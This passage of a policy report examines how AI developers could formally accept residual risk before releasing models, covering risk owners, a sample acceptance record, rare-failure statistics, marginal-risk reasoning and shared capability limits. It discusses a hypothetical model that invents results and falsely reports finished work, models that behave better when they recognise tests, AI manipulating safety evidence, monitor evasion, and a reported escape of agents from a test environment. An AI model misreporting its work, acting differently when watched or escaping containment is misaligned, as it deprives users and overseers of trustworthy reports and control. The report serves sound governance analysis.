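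A general instruction to prefer speed is therefore not a risk acceptance under the department's safety standard, because it does not identify a hazard, a configuration or a likelihood. If an AI system later causes an accident, investigators will know from the instruction that Hegseth encouraged the department to take such risks, but they will need another document to find out who accepted the risk of that system.

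### Who could find out who accepted what

The federal waiver summaries come closest to letting the public identify who is responsible, because the memorandum specifies which official grants a waiver and a reader can look up who held that post at the time. The summary shows which safeguard the official waived and why. However, it may reveal little about the remaining risk, and an agency that follows every minimum practice publishes no waiver even if its system is still dangerous.

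EU rules produce the fullest account of which risks a developer accepted and why, but mainly for the regulator. Developers must keep track of their key decisions and give the AI Office evidence of them on request. The office could ask who approved a release, but developers need not gather this information in one place until it asks, and by then some of it may be missing, as GAO found with Davis-Besse. The public gets at most a summary with commercially sensitive details removed.

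In California, outsiders can compare a company's published framework with its summary of a model's risks. If the framework names a decision-maker, they can work out which position was responsible, though not always which person. OpenAI's framework names one, but Google's does not. Companies send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's emergency office in confidence, and citizens cannot request them under California's public records law.

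## Applying formal risk acceptance to AI releases

Governments now require AI developers to write down much of their reasoning about dangerous models, but they don't require anyone to formally accept the remaining risk by signing for it. Some researchers want developers to adopt more of the risk acceptance procedure used in safety-critical engineering, including named risk owners.

### Proposals for risk owners

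*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapts practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A senior manager would own each risk and make the decisions about it. A chief risk officer would challenge those decisions without owning any risk, and the board would oversee senior managers with help from independent auditors.

The developer would first set a risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, and then work out which safeguards each level of ability requires. In the paper's invented example, a model that solves 60 per cent of the tasks in a hacking test needs a stated level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 per cent. Campos and colleagues admit that linking test scores to risks is still difficult. They also recommend doing most of this work before the final training run, when there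 is less pressure to meet a release date.

They suggest a register that lists each risk with its owner, its level before and after safeguards, and a plan for managing it. The suggested entries do not include who accepted the residual risk, who disagreed or when the decision expires, so a developer would also need an acceptance record.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a template for developers who want to follow the EU code of practice. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer that goes ahead only after judging the risks acceptable. METR says it does not believe the template would reduce risks to acceptable levels.

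Few developers had named risk owners by 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), another version of the assessment of twelve companies' frameworks, found that only Microsoft explicitly did so. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

### A record for an invented model

Suppose a developer wants to release Heron, a hypothetical model that does office and programming work with little supervision. When Heron cannot finish a task before a deadline, it sometimes makes up the results and reports that it has finished. The developer could write an acceptance record like the one for the chemical plant's pump.

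| Part of the record | Entry for Heron | Could a developer fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Under deadline pressure, the model sometimes reports invented results as real. | Yes |
| Likelihood | 18 false reports in 2,000 tests with impossible deadlines. Chance of severe harm: unknown. | Partly. Tests can measure common failures but not rare disasters. |
| Severity | Usually wasted work. At worst, a false safety result that leads someone to use a dangerous system. | Partly. Nobody can list every use. |
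| Measures taken | A second model checks Heron's logs and caught 80 per cent of planted false reports. Heron cannot make payments or run safety tests. | Yes |
| Why not more | Retraining removed most false reports but made the rest harder to detect. Another attempt would take three months. | Yes |
| Criterion applied | The company's own rule that the benefits must outweigh the risks. | Partly. There is no agreed numerical limit. |
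| Signer | The chief executive, by name, with the date. | Yes |
| Agreement and dissent | The head of safety disagrees and wants the three months. An outside evaluator has seen the tests but cannot block the release. | Partly. The developer can record dissent, but usually no independent person can force the decision upwards. |
| Conditions and expiry | Valid for this version and these tools. Lapses after three months, or at once after retraining or a serious false report. | Yes |

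A developer could complete five of the nine entries now, including the signer and the expiry date. The other four are incomplete for different reasons. Estimating the chance of a disaster is a scientific problem, but a company could immediately give its head of safety the right to appeal to the board.

### Estimating rare failures

Engineers can estimate how often a part fails from years of flight or factory records. A new AI model has no such record, and its predecessors may have behaved differently.

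This matters less for common failures. Heron made 18 false reports in 2,000 tests, which suggests a true rate between about 0.5 and 1.4 per cent under those conditions. If customers gave it 100,000 such tasks a day, they could expect about 900 false reports, of which the second model would miss about 180. The signer would be accepting that Heron regularly deceives customers, mostly in minor ways.

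Rare disasters are much harder to estimate. If a failure never occurs in a number of independent tests, its true rate could still, with 95 per cent confidence, be as high as about

3 ÷ number of tests.

If 2,000 tests produce no severe harm, the 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of severe harm is about 1 in 670 tasks. At 100,000 tasks a day, a rate that high would mean about 150 cases of severe harm daily. For catastrophic failures in aviation, Campos and colleagues cite a figure of 1 in a billion per flight hour. Showing that an AI system's rate per task was below 1 in a billion would take about three billion tests without severe harm.

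They propose that, for now, developers describe a harmful scenario in words and have experts estimate its probability. Their example tolerance is at most a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. That seems very high, but outsiders can object to a published figure more easily than to the word "acceptable". The experts' estimates would still be hard to check against experience.

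The developer should therefore also limit what can happen if the estimate is wrong. Keeping Heron away from payments and safety tests prevents some serious harms no matter how often it lies. When evidence is missing, the developer could follow the US defence rule for critical software and treat the risk as high, so that a more senior person has to decide.

### Finding requirements to waive

A tank that can't withstand the required pressure needs a waiver, but few AI requirements are that specific. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" even about major steps like pausing development. A company can hardly breach a commitment worded that way, so it would rarely need a waiver.

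But some requirements could be precise. The August 2025 edition of METR's template sets a threshold for models that succeed half the time at hacking tasks that would take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of anyone who gets access to its advanced hacking abilities. A developer that wanted to skip the identity checks for a hospital in an emergency could request a waiver, state a compensating measure and set an end date.

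Procedural requirements are easier still. A developer could promise to finish every planned safety test before release, and anyone could check whether it had. Because companies can rewrite their own rules, they would also need to adopt NASA's principle that relaxing a safety requirement counts as accepting a risk.

### Models that recognise a test

The test results mean less if Heron behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose it recognised 1,200 of the 2,000 tests and was honest in all of them. The 18 false reports then came from the other 800, a rate of 2.25 per cent. If it instead recognised 1,900 tests, the rate in the remaining 100 was 18 per cent, twenty times the figure in the record.

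Developers acknowledge this problem. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. In the February edition of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic also warned that AI systems might eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence, and it recommended very high standards of proof at that point.

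A developer can partly correct for test awareness by comparing obvious tests with realistic ones and with monitored everyday work. If Heron lies more often in everyday work, the signer should use that rate. The developer should also be cautious about the 80 per cent detection rate, because staff planted the false reports used to measure it, and Heron may hide its own better. Restrictions on access are more reliable than either figure, provided Heron cannot get round them.

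These checks cannot prove that a model will behave well in untested situations. The record should therefore state how much of the case for release depends on the assumption that the model does not recognise the tests, so that the signer does not treat that assumption as a test result.

### Updates and internal use

Developers change models after release, and a new tool can make an unchanged model more dangerous. The defence standard handles a similar problem by tying each risk acceptance to a stated configuration. In METR's template, the developer runs light tests during development at each doubling of effective computing power, after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or new teams get access to it. The developer also does a full assessment before the model goes on sale and whenever it changes materially.

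A chief executive can't study every small update. A less senior person could accept updates that tests show to be no riskier than the version the chief executive approved. Comparing each update only with the previous one could miss a gradual rise in risk. If twelve updates each raised Heron's rate of false reports by 5 per cent, each change would be too small to notice, but together they would raise the rate by about 80 per cent.

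A signature at release also comes too late to prevent harm during development. Before the July attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment, and the company did not discover the incident until days later, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A developer should therefore accept the risk in writing before it gives a powerful model tools or internet access, even for a test. This is feasible, since Anthropic's August report describes a review before internal use.

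### Written admissions in court

A company's lawyers may object to this process because a signed record could become evidence against the company. If Heron caused a serious accident, for example, the victims' lawyers would quote the head of safety's objection.

Plaintiffs can use a company's own words in a lawsuit, as the complaint about the escaped agents does. The Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen and two other groups filed it in San Francisco on 12 November 2026 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". It also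 cites Anthropic's statement to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident.

These warnings were public before anyone sued, so leaving the danger out of a release file would do little to hide that the companies knew about it. A company selling shares to the public also has to tell investors about major risks. A good record can help the company's defence, because it shows which precautions the company took and why it rejected others.

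Still, a signed statement that one model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster would give a company's opponents stronger evidence against that model than a general warning about AI would. A judge could also use the statement to stop that model without halting the whole industry.

A rule like the one that keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits could do the same for employees' written warnings. It should not cover every risk a company writes down, because a developer could then describe a danger, release the model anyway, and still be protected.

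### Marginal risk

A developer may argue that its model adds little danger because people could get similar help elsewhere. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis, which its February policy defined as arguing that its own systems pose relatively less risk given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". When the argument plays a major role in a decision, the board and trust must approve it. Anthropic must also compare its models' abilities and safeguards with its competitors', explain the benefits of going ahead, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

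Google DeepMind also considers what other public models can do. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's framework includes comparisons with competitors too, and noted that Meta counted a model as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat.

The reasoning is sometimes sound. METR's template, for example, requires strong protection against theft only for models at least as capable as one that anyone can already download, because a thief would gain little from stealing a weaker one.

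It can fail badly when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers each release a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Each model has a 40 per cent chance that attackers find a way round its safeguards this year, independently of the others. If they get round at least one, there is a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack. The total risk is

0.10 × (1 − 0.6⁵) ≈ 9.2 per cent.

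If one developer withdrew its model, the risk from the other four would be

0.10 × (1 − 0.6⁴) ≈ 8.7 per cent.

Each developer can therefore truthfully claim to add only about half a percentage point. The five claims add up to 2.6 points, but the five models together add 9.2. The claims fall short because each developer treats the other four models as already released and so counts its own as the last. If they had released their models one after another, the first would have added 4 points, the second 2.4, and so on down to 0.5 for the fifth.

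Weaker safeguards make the claims look better.

| Chance of getting round each model's safeguards | Total yearly risk of an attack | Risk each developer claims to add |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.1% | 0.66 points |
| 40% | 9.2% | 0.52 points |
| 80% | 10.0% | 0.01 points |

When attackers can probably bypass the safeguards on any of the models, removing one model barely changes the total risk. A 0.1-point limit on marginal risk would therefore approve all five models if their safeguards were very weak, but reject all five if their safeguards were good.

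A developer deciding alone can reply that withdrawing would reduce the risk by only half a point and deprive its customers of the benefits. That is correct if the other four would carry on. But its release may prompt competitors to release sooner, and waiting may make it easier for them to wait too. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September. Leading developers can evidently delay, so they should not describe one another's risks as unavoidable without evidence.

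An acceptance record should therefore state the model's own risk (4 per cent in the example), the total risk from all similar models, and the marginal figure. The signer can then use the comparison without hiding the danger. This would not solve the whole problem, because none of the five signers has authority over the 9.2 per cent total. Only a government, or the developers by agreement, could decide whether to accept it.

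### Who could refuse

A developer could start with its own head of safety. For Heron, this person could have the independence of a NASA technical authority, with disagreements going to the board. The head of safety's career would still depend on the company, and the board also has a duty to the company's business.

Outside evaluators are more independent but may have less power. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes laws requiring risk assessments, audits and "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with some. They could catch a misleading test report before release, but access alone does not give them the authority to stop the release.

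The public may also be unable to check their conclusions. In a recent report that Anthropic commissioned, METR estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026), Anthropic redacted the evidence METR had found most useful. METR had seen that evidence, so its judgement is worth more than a reader's guess, but readers have to trust both organisations.

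A regulator could refuse a release and consider all five developers' risks together. Anthropic's February policy suggested that third parties should decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Few officials have the necessary expertise yet, and a regulator that depended on the companies for its analysis could repeat the mistakes made at Davis-Besse. It would be better for embedded evaluators to report to the regulator and be funded by a levy on all developers. The company's signer would remain responsible for the decision to release, but the regulator could block the release.

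### Shared limits

Limits that apply to every developer would weaken the excuse that others will go ahead anyway. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do.

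OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If a model always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of 1 in 8, its perplexity is 8. A better model might give it 1 in 6, for a perplexity of 6. OpenAI's chief scientist had argued for this measure a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), and published the company's own scores. Part of its appeal is that it covers many abilities at once, so developers would not need a separate limit for each.

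Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own, but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

OpenAI's models illustrate the objection. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of their pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, with their scores on an index of general ability. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A rule against releasing models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

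A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that publicly downloadable models held to a fixed perplexity improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best such models overall. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies' models, but if it were true, a cap could at most roughly halve the pace. A cap might also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be less safe.

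Kaplan would combine a measure of a model's ability after all training, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the figures. This proposal is a better basis for a limit because it covers more of what makes a model dangerous and includes a way to check compliance. But it would be harder to agree on, since developers would have to settle three measures and the tests behind them.

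*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. Someone would also have to decide whether a developer's safeguards were good enough for it to go beyond a limit. If each developer decided for itself, the limit would do little more than the developer's existing framework.

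Companies that agree on limits among themselves also face a legal risk. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a September suit alleging that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, at the expense of paying subscribers. Within the same two months, AI companies also faced a lawsuit for refusing to stop. Congress could address both complaints by setting the limits in law and naming the official who decides whether a developer may exceed them.
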